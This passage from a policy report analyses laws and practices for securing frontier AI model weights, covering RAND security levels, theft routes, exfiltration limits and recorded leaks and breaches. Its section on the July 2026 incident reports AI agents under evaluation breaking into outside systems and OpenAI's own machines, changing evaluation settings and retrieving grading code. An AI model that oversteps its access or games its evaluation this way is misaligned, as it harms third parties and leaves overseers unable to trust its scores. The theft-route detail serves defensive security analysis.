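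Fines of this size may not change what a company spends on security. In the invented example from the earlier explanation of liability, a developer saved $7 million a year by choosing basic security over strong security. Even if the developer were certain to be fined $1 million every year, it would still save money. The European maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million. A 1 in 40 chance of paying that each year has an expected cost of €7.5 million, which would outweigh the saving if a euro is worth about a dollar.

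### A federal bill with auditors

An October 2023 executive order required some developers to tell the federal government how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated 22 July 2026, would go much further. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have to publish a framework if, over the previous three years, it had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

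Like SB 53, the bill requires the framework to describe how the developer secures weights that are not public. It adds a regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. These could include a security level, though the bill doesn't require one. Without a required level, a company could comply by following a weak plan.

An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge, at least once every six months, whether the framework was good enough. The annual audit alone would approve a company that followed a weak framework. Victims of a catastrophe could sue verifiers only for wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for careless verification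 would be the loss of the licence.

The bill would also close California's reporting gap. All frontier model developers, including those too small to need a framework, would have to report unauthorised access to the weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if it caused no injury. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so hiding a theft for 100 days could cost $100 million, far more than the example fine for late reporting in the plan by Mitch and colleagues.

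In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions a developer's "storage" of a model, but the emergency power does not. The power might therefore not cover a dangerous model that nobody was using, even if thieves could easily copy it.

### Which duties apply before harm

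| Provision | Sets a security level? | Binds deployers and cloud hosts? | Covers models kept in-house? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Only "adequate" | No | Disputed | The AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for insiders and non-state attackers; the company decides about states | No | Yes, for signatories' models within the Act's scope | The company or its reviewers; the AI Office receives reports |
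| California's SB 53 | No, only a published plan | No | Yes | The attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, only a published plan | No | Probably | A state office; the attorney general can sue |
| House bill | Not itself, but a regulator could | Only through emergency orders | Yes | Yearly auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers |

These provisions can also be sorted by what triggers a penalty, as the four grades of CAP law were.

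| What the holder can be penalised for | Where | Closest gun law |
|---|---|---|
| Lacking a required safeguard, such as encryption | EU Code of Practice | The strictest grade: an unlocked gun is enough |
| Inadequate security, even without a theft | EU AI Act | The second strictest: a child is likely to gain access |
| Breaking its own published plan | California, New York, House bill | None |
| Failing to report a theft | EU Code of Practice, House bill | Duty to report a stolen gun |
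| Failing to report a theft that led to death or injury | California | A weaker version of the same duty |

A published-plan law can lead to a penalty before any harm occurs, as the strictest gun laws can, but it lets the company write the rule it must follow. A comparable gun law would let each owner choose and publish a storage method, and would fine only owners who didn't follow their own method. The European provisions are closer to the strict CAP laws, which have the more encouraging record, though the evidence for them is weak.

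### Deployers, cloud hosts and models kept in-house

A customer that runs a licensed frontier model on its own machines also holds the weights, but Article 55 binds only the provider. SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives bill bind whoever trained the model. Other computer security laws may apply to the customer, but they were not written with model weights in mind. Cloud hosts are in a similar position.

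Developers can partly fill this gap through contracts. A signatory of the EU Code has to account for every stored copy of its unreleased weights, so it has a reason to demand security from its cloud host. But contracts protect the developer's interests, and a developer might accept weaker terms to win a large customer.

States could also set some security rules, even if the House bill became law. The bill would stop them from placing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the California and New York laws. States could still regulate deployers, so they could require on-site customers to meet a security standard. They could apparently set such a standard for developers too, because security itself is not on the bill's list of reserved subjects, but they could not make developers hire outsiders to check compliance.

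The AI Act's treatment of models that never leave the developer is already in dispute. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The same uncertainty affects weight theft. A developer's newest model may be its most dangerous, and the company may hold it for months before selling access. If the Act applies only once a model is on the European market, the security duty could start after the period when the weights are most valuable to a thief.

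*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act itself says relatively little about malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive cybersecurity measures. Much of Europe's protection therefore depends on a document that companies may decline to sign. A company that declines must still provide "adequate" security, but the AI Office would have to argue about what "adequate" means.

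### What companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to guard unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders. They also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. Stelling and colleagues counted 12 published frameworks in late 2025, so at least four of the 16 had missed the deadline.

Their study graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by adopting one another's existing practices. Protection against theft falls under risk treatment, where the median was 21 per cent.

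These scores measure what companies have committed to, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent security and a two-page framework would score badly. The benchmark is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. Still, SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, so a low score means the law has little to enforce. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions.

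Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made companies' commitments less specific or less strict without a clear justification. Anthropic narrowed its commitment on weight security in May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a new model. The revised policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard was meant to stop. An accurate narrow promise is better than a broad one the company can't keep, but people outside the company who relied on the earlier wording would have expected more protection. Insiders are also among the hardest thieves to stop.

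In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels as a guide and recommended security from about SL2 to SL4 as a model's abilities became more dangerous. It also warned that one company's security does much less good if others don't match it. This is a fair point, since attackers could turn to a less secure company's model, but it also gives every company an excuse to wait for the others, which a common legal minimum would remove.

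### California's suit against OpenAI

Even without a statute on weight security, a court may soon consider how far a developer is liable for inadequate safeguards. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The state claims that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and that the break-in was a foreseeable result, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

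California's case against OpenAI is easier to win than one over stolen weights would be. It is clear whose agents broke in, and the harm did not depend on an independent criminal's actions. Neither would usually be true after a theft of weights, so a win for California would not establish that a developer is liable for harm done with its stolen weights.

The case could still help later plaintiffs if the court described reasonable safeguards for a frontier model. A company's own framework might serve as evidence of what it knew it should do, just as the police warning did in Colin Gray's trial. That would give companies another reason to write vague frameworks, unless regulators set the minimum contents. If OpenAI wins because the attack was unforeseeable, that defence will be weaker for the next developer, since this attack has now happened.

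### Cost, small firms and open release

Critics of security duties argue that they cost too much and favour the largest companies. The American provisions address this mainly through size thresholds. The House bill requires a framework only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A security programme costing $2 million a year would add at most 0.6 per cent to that spending over the same period. A much stronger programme could cost many times more, but it would still be a modest part of a budget of that size.

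Thresholds based on money can miss a small company that holds a dangerous model, such as one that bought the weights from a failed competitor. The EU avoids this by looking at capabilities and computing power, but its rules may cover firms that can't easily afford the measures. The exemption for models weaker than an open-weight one reduces this problem by freeing small developers that trail the best public models from the security commitments. The Code's drafters warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which captured only a handful of models at first, might not remain appropriate.

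The security provisions do not support another worry, that a duty to guard weights would become a ban on publishing them. SB 53 concerns unreleased weights, the House bill concerns non-public ones, and the Code's security commitment ends when the developer makes the weights available for download. Other parts of these texts could still discourage publication. The Code requires a signatory to show that a model's overall risks are acceptable, and the House bill treats the release of weights as a change that calls for a new risk assessment.

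A security duty on its own could encourage developers to publish model weights. A developer that found the required protection too expensive could end the duty by releasing the weights to everyone, which would be worse than a theft by one group that kept them to itself. To prevent this, legislators have to regulate the decision to publish a dangerous model as well as the security of private copies.

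## Security assessments of AI developers and deployers

A weight-security law cannot make a company stop attackers that no known safeguard stops, so what it can achieve depends on how well holders can protect their copies today, and against which attackers. Most of the public evidence on this comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights and from ratings that use its five security levels.

### How RAND rated the attacks

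RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They included a method if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

| Category of attack | Routes | Did the experts agree how feasible they were? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Mostly |
| Stealing or misusing logins | 4 | Mostly |
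| Defeating the access-control system | 4 | Mostly |
| Going around the main security system | 3 | Mostly |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | They agreed that nobody knew |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Often not |
| Physical access | 7 | Often not |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | Often not |
| Recruiting, planting or pressuring people | 5 | Often not |

The study then scored the feasibility of each route from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five classes of attacker, one for each security level. Of the 32 experts interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six in national security. They revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops, but most commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND describes the final scores as a rough centre of opinion, not an average.

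Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remain. The scores therefore don't give the chance that a particular developer will lose its model. They are more useful for showing which safeguards matter against which attackers. Eight of the routes were probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals could leave all eight undefended, when an intelligence agency would need only one of them.

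RAND warns that the scores may be too low for states, because most state operations never become public. The scores also date from 2024, and AI has since become much better at finding flaws in software. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a field-wide agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, warns that AI lets attackers find weaknesses and launch attacks on a larger scale. Defenders can use the same tools, so it is unclear which side has gained more.

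### What each level adds

RAND assigned each safeguard to the lowest security level at which an attacker could plausibly use the attack route that the safeguard blocks. Experts then adjusted the list for each level, partly to provide backup if one safeguard failed.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where copies may be | On servers, if every copy meets the same rules | In a few centrally managed places | In isolated storage | On a network with no outside connection, except for copies in public use |
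| Who tests the security | An accredited outside firm | An elite outside team that also plays the insider | Testers who know how intelligence agencies work and regularly try to remove the weights | As SL4, plus a constant search for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of security | No number given | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, but SL5 assumes a much greater effort. The attacker at SL4 is an institution that can run operations at that level more than 100 times a year, while the attacker at SL5 uses its full resources against only a handful of targets. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* compares the SL5 effort to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. That budget is roughly a thousand times that of the outside attackers that the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to plan for.

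It is uncertain whether SL4 or SL5 would work. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The measures that slow research the most were the most controversial.

### Fewer people and fewer copies

At SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and at most 20 could copy them. Making a full copy would also require approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people in total, but others considered that unnecessary or unrealistic.

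An invented example shows how much these limits could reduce the risk of theft. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights if able to. If 100 people can each copy the file alone, the chance that at least one of them is a thief is 9.5 per cent. Cutting the group to 20 lowers the chance to 2 per cent. If every copy also needs two people's approval, two dishonest people among the 20 would have to find each other, and the chance that the group even includes two is about 1 in 5,000.

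The real benefit of two-person approval is probably smaller. A busy colleague may approve a request without reading it, and an outsider may take over two accounts at once. The SL5 Standard therefore requires at least one of the two people to have passed the company's most thorough background check. It also calls for software to enforce the rule, so that nobody can skip it in a hurry.

Restricting access is difficult because researchers' tools often need the full weights. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work did not meet its SL3 rules. To comply, a developer would have to rebuild these tools or move the work into isolated rooms.

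### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave a system slows a thief down. A terabyte takes 2.8 hours to leave at 100 megabytes a second and 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second. RAND gives an example of a much tighter limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, for researchers who run their own code on the weights.

| What the thief takes | At 100 megabytes a second | At 1 megabyte a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
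|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file, 1 terabyte | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 285 years |
| A version compressed to a quarter | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 71 years |
| A tenth of the file | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 29 years |

The last two rows matter because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND observes that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored less precisely, and that part of a model might be dangerous by itself. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the file.

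A slower transfer helps only if somebody notices the theft. Suppose a company has a 20 per cent chance each day of detecting a theft in progress. A thief would then have a 97 per cent chance of taking the terabyte undetected at 100 megabytes a second, but only 8 per cent at 1 megabyte a second, or 52 per cent if the file is compressed. Against a state whose intruders are harder to find, the daily chance of detection might be 1 per cent, and the thief would get away with the full file at the slower speed 89 per cent of the time. The limit of 400 kilobytes an hour protects the weights even if nobody is watching, provided the thief cannot get around it, so the SL5 Standard calls for hardware to enforce it.

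Limits for individual users can also add up to a large total. RAND's rule for this kind of access is that less than 1 per cent of the weights' size should leave in a year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. But RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. With perhaps 50 such accounts, that allows 600 gigabytes a year. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take a compressed copy in five months, so a regulator should check the combined limit for all accounts.

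RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits would interfere with legitimate use. They could interfere with a public chatbot, because a limit of 1 megabyte a second allows only 5,000 conversations at once if each produces about 200 characters a second. A service with millions of users would need a much looser limit or would have to run in many separate places, each with its own copy of the model to protect. Limits work best for a model that only the developer's staff use. They do little against distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

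### Isolated networks and approved chips

Under the SL5 Standard, a company would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", small networks inside a larger company network that has no internet connection. Each enclave would occupy a single building. Only software the company had tested and digitally signed could run in an enclave, and researchers could not write and try out code there. Experiments that do not need direct access to the weights, including those designed by AI models, would run elsewhere on the company's network.

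The enclaves could not be directly networked to one another. Anything too large for the data limit would have to be moved between them on encrypted drives. The standard acknowledges that this could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, and it requests evidence on whether long-distance links can be made safe enough.

Even in an isolated system, a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. The standard would allow decryption only inside AI chips that can prove their identity and show that they are running approved software. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not read it without defeating the protections on one of those chips or stealing the key.

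Chips on the market cannot yet do everything the standard requires. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor, so an attacker who compromises that processor may bypass the protection. Manufacturers' security claims also generally exclude physical attacks, and current chips cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Because new hardware features take years to develop, the standard urges AI companies to involve chipmakers during chip design.

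### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The sources for the rating were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

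Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because outsiders can learn about a company's policies, staff and suppliers but can't see whether old copies of the weights remain on a forgotten server. RAND could have missed good safeguards as well as lapses, so the true level of security could be higher or lower than it assessed.

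Anthropic's statements are nevertheless consistent with the rating. According to Faisal, the company's August 2026 risk report puts two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine previously unknown software flaws. SL3 covers insiders, so a company that doesn't claim to stop the most capable ones is probably not fully at that level, even if it keeps out criminals.

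The risk report adds that no frontier developer meets the higher bar. Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' systems, just as RAND could not inspect Anthropic's, but other assessments agree. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on Substack, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. These assessments may rely on some of the same public information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. Google DeepMind's recommendation of up to SL4 does not show that the company has reached that level.

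Companies are trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026) wrote in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. RAND's SL4 list calls for this kind of experience. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the SL5 Standard, which suggests that the companies take the threat seriously but not that they have adopted the standard's measures.

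Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. Six weeks is long enough to remove unnecessary copies of the weights and tighten access to them, but not to build isolated data centres or wait for new chips. The delay might bring the company closer to a full SL3, but is very unlikely to bring it to SL4.

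Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND thanked for contributing to its 2024 study, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to. She pointed to the mismatch between their warnings about AI and their spending on security. Liability theory predicts this mismatch for a company that would bear only part of the cost of a theft.

### Copies at cloud hosts and customer sites

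The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic provide little information about the companies that run models for users. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains why the risk changes once training ends. During training, the weights change constantly and stay in a few closely managed clusters. A finished model no longer changes, and providers copy it to many rented machines, where it remains in the chips' memory for long periods. This gives a thief more places to look and more time to collect the pieces.

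Jain and colleagues identify three kinds of attacker who might reach the weights without breaking into the software that runs the model: another customer of the same data centre, someone controlling a neighbouring chip, and someone with physical access to the server. RAND's SL3 list addresses the first two by requiring machines that no other organisation uses. A deployer that rents space on shared machines therefore does not meet SL3, even if the developer's own copy is well protected.

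Confidential computing, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured as a next step, encrypts data as it travels between processors and controls which software can read the chip's memory. But the weights in that memory are not encrypted, so someone who can probe the chip may still be able to read them. The protection also has to cover every component involved, because a single unprotected machine can undermine it. According to Jain and colleagues, most models run without confidential computing, partly because it makes answers take about 10 to 20 per cent longer.

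CloakLM scatters a model's weights around the chip's memory so that a thief who copies the raw data gets a jumble. It works on existing hardware and hardly slows the model. But it offers no protection if the attacker has taken over the server's operating system, and its designers aim only to make theft more expensive. They tested it on models whose weights anyone can download, so how well it works in practice for companies running closed models has yet to be shown.

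Customer sites are probably the hardest to protect. The customer owns the building and can open the machines, and current chips were not designed to resist an owner who wants to extract the weights. A developer can choose its customers carefully, but each additional site increases the risk of theft. If every site had a 1 per cent chance of a theft each year, a model held at 50 sites would have a 39 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year.

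The best protection for the most dangerous models is often to offer them only over the internet. If a customer cannot use a model that way, the developer could supply a less capable one or keep control of the machines. Gekker's experts ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth in importance. Such a module could eventually make customer sites safer, but someone still has to design and build it.

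### Cost, lost speed and government help

Few public estimates exist of what SL4 or SL5 would cost. Guards and locked rooms may cost little compared with chips. If confidential computing made every answer take 10 to 20 per cent longer, and each machine served fewer users as a result, a company would need 10 to 20 per cent more machines to provide the same service. If the company spent $10 billion a year on running models, a hypothetical but plausible figure, the extra machines would cost $1–2 billion a year. Better chips would reduce this cost, and a model used only by the company's own staff would need far fewer machines.

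Lost research time may matter more to a company racing its competitors. If approval and testing add one day to a four-day experiment, a researcher who runs one experiment at a time completes 20 per cent fewer. Running several at once would reduce the loss. RAND says that SL4 requires much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels, but it gives no percentage.

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says SL5 could take five years of research and development. The task force behind the SL5 Standard aims for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This depends on companies ordering buildings and hardware well before they need them. RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and nothing since then suggests that any company has reached it.

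Some steps need little or no outside help, while others are beyond any AI company.

| Step | Who has to act | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies, two-person approval, data limits on research access | Each holder | Now |
| Regular attempts by skilled testers to remove the weights | Each holder, with outside testers | Now, though few testers know how states work |
| Isolated data centres | Developers and data-centre companies | After years of planning and building |
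| Chips that resist physical attack | Chipmakers | After years of design |
| Background checks as deep as those for government secrets | Government, through contracts or new law | Unknown |
| Warnings based on secret intelligence; deterring foreign states | Government | Whenever it chooses to |

Private companies lack a government's legal powers to investigate their staff, and the SL5 Standard leaves open whether private checks can ever be good enough. Governments also have stronger encryption equipment, which they normally reserve for themselves and their contractors. But a developer that accepts government help may struggle to hire foreign researchers if its staff need government clearance, and officials could use their role in security to gain influence over the company.

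Gekker's experts ranked a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI as the most important priority. No holder of model weights can provide that, whatever the law requires. The most cost-effective priorities were more modest, including a shared library of security advice and a specification for the best kind of team to hire to test security by attacking it. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

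### Which attackers a duty could stop

A duty to reach SL3 is realistic now. It could stop amateurs, opportunistic professionals and most criminal groups, and would make theft by employees harder. But the two leading developers seem to be close to that level already. In the formula for misuse, *c* counts only holders who improve because of the law, so an SL3 duty would probably change less at those companies than at deployers and smaller developers, whose security nobody appears to have assessed publicly. Its main benefit at the leading companies would be to strengthen their protection against insiders, where they still fall short.

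Companies will need longer to reach SL4, the security level meant to stop routine operations by intelligence agencies. A law could require the available SL4 measures at once, such as data limits and tests by people with experience of state operations, and set a later deadline for those that depend on new buildings and chips. A company that waited until the last year could not meet that deadline, so the regulator would have to check early that the company had ordered what it needed.

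A law requiring SL5 today would in effect forbid companies to hold the model, because no company can currently promise to stop a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. Legislators might want that for a sufficiently dangerous model, but they should then ban it explicitly, since a company that cannot comply may otherwise pay the fine and keep the model. By about 2029, SL5 may be achievable for models that a developer uses only internally. It is much less likely for a model that millions of people use over the internet, because each answer has to leave the protected network.

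## Recorded leaks, thefts and break-ins at AI companies

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The report covers advanced general-purpose models, and a year later nobody appears to have confirmed the theft of a complete frontier model. Hackers did take an image-generation model from a smaller company in 2022. In November 2026, another smaller company, which runs models for other businesses, disclosed that intruders had reached its customers' unfinished models.

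### Why an empty record is weak evidence

The known leaks of finished weights became public because somebody posted the files online. An intelligence agency or criminal group that wanted a model for its own use would not post them, and the company might not notice the theft because it would still have its own copy. The public record therefore mostly covers thefts by people who did not mind them becoming public.

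Companies can also keep quiet about break-ins they do notice. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. OpenAI told its employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. Outsiders learned of the break-in only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI had believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models, so even a strict duty to report stolen weights would not have covered the case.

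The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against frequent theft, but it hardly helps to distinguish a handful of thefts from none. Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies notice a third of thefts and disclose half of those, so that one theft in six becomes public. The chance that none became public would then be 40 per cent if there had been five thefts and 16 per cent if there had been ten.

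### Three sets of weights that got out

In October 2022, hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sold AI tools for writing stories and generating pictures. Its image model soon spread on file-sharing networks. Hobbyists ran it without paying and blended it into their own models, and the company could not get it back.

Meta's language model LLaMA leaked without a break-in. Meta announced it in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the model on laptops. Two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks. In July, Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so the leak gave most people access to a model of this kind less than five months early.

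In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unusually capable language model to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak to its source.

Better security at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented either leak, because both companies had deliberately given the weights to outside recipients. A legal duty on those recipients might have helped, but mainly by making them more careful about which employees could copy the file. Once someone has a copy and wants to publish it, only the threat of a penalty can stop them. An anonymous leaker may not take that threat seriously, though watermarks would make it more credible.

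### The breaches at Fireworks AI

Most laws on weight security do not cover deployers like Fireworks AI, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, the company discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, it reported no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report. Later that month, criminals attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines and reached those machines through it, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

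On 9 November Fireworks revised its account. Investigators had found that the first breach also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). ("Secrets" are passwords and keys that let people or programs into a system.) Even with professional investigators, the company took 34 days from discovering the intrusion to announce that models were involved. Any law that requires a report within a few days should therefore also require updates, because a company may at first wrongly conclude that its weights are safe.

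The attackers may not have been after the unfinished models. Fireworks linked the first breach to a criminal group seeking money, and connected its troubles to "LLMJacking", in which hackers resell access to language models and the victim is billed for the use. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Some of the unfinished models were probably adapted from open-weight ones, and stealing these adapted versions would have given a thief little dangerous ability beyond what the downloadable originals offered.

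The stolen keys did more visible damage. Cursor, which makes programming software, reported that a key compromised at Fireworks had let attackers into several of its internal systems and some customer data. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026), the attack led to a malicious version of a popular extension being distributed through Cursor's marketplace. A law that required a company like Fireworks to secure only its model weights would not address this kind of harm, though many of the same precautions would help protect both weights and keys.

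The breaches also hurt Fireworks commercially. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the software company Notion stopped using Fireworks to run open-weight models, and that Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading their own datasets. But investors had valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July, and it was still discussing new funding at a valuation of $30–40 billion when it announced the second breach.

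### Insiders

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. Ding was also working with two Chinese technology companies at the time, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

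According to the indictment, Google found the early uploads only after it learned in late December 2023 that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. The first upload had taken place about 19 months earlier. A smaller organization would probably do no better, since Google is one of the world's most experienced technology companies and the files were going to an account on its own cloud service.

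Ding took know-how, which a duty to guard weights would not cover. A rival may value know-how more than a finished model, because know-how also helps the rival build its next model. Criminals who want to misuse a model would have little use for chip designs. The case is therefore better evidence that insiders can take valuable files unnoticed than that insider theft leads to misuse.

Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there "under false identities" and that it expected more to try, Constantin reports. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure people after they join. Vetting applicants can't deal with pressure that comes later, which is an argument for limiting what any one employee can copy.

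### The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had accessed a limited set of its internal datasets and several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on its platform. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its own models were responsible (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Fortune (2026) confirmed that the agents had also breached code that a customer was running on the machines of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

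OpenAI says that on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, five of the agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). The evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

None of these accounts includes a theft of weights. Still, an agent that can run commands on a developer's research computers may be closer to the weights than most outside hackers get. Legislators wrote the existing duties to guard against outsiders and disloyal employees. A definition of unauthorised access should also cover a company's own AI agents, so that a developer could not treat an agent's copying of the weights as an internal matter.

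### Access without the weights

Some people have gained access to restricted models without obtaining the weights. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside contractor's systems. Anthropic could still cut these users off because they had no copy of the weights.

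Distillation happens on a much larger scale. In a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. A token is a word or part of one. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew.

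The agencies describe distillation as a legitimate technique in itself, but they allege that the six companies broke the American developers' terms of use and got around regional restrictions, often through resellers known as "transfer stations". For example, they allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

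At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. The agencies call DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but $150,000 would add less than 3 per cent to that figure. DeepSeek's larger saving would be the research and computing that American companies had already paid for.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and R1 had already come out in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used the newer models for later versions of V3, but then the agencies' dates would be wrong. The list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b,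 whose weights OpenAI makes freely available. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears". The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

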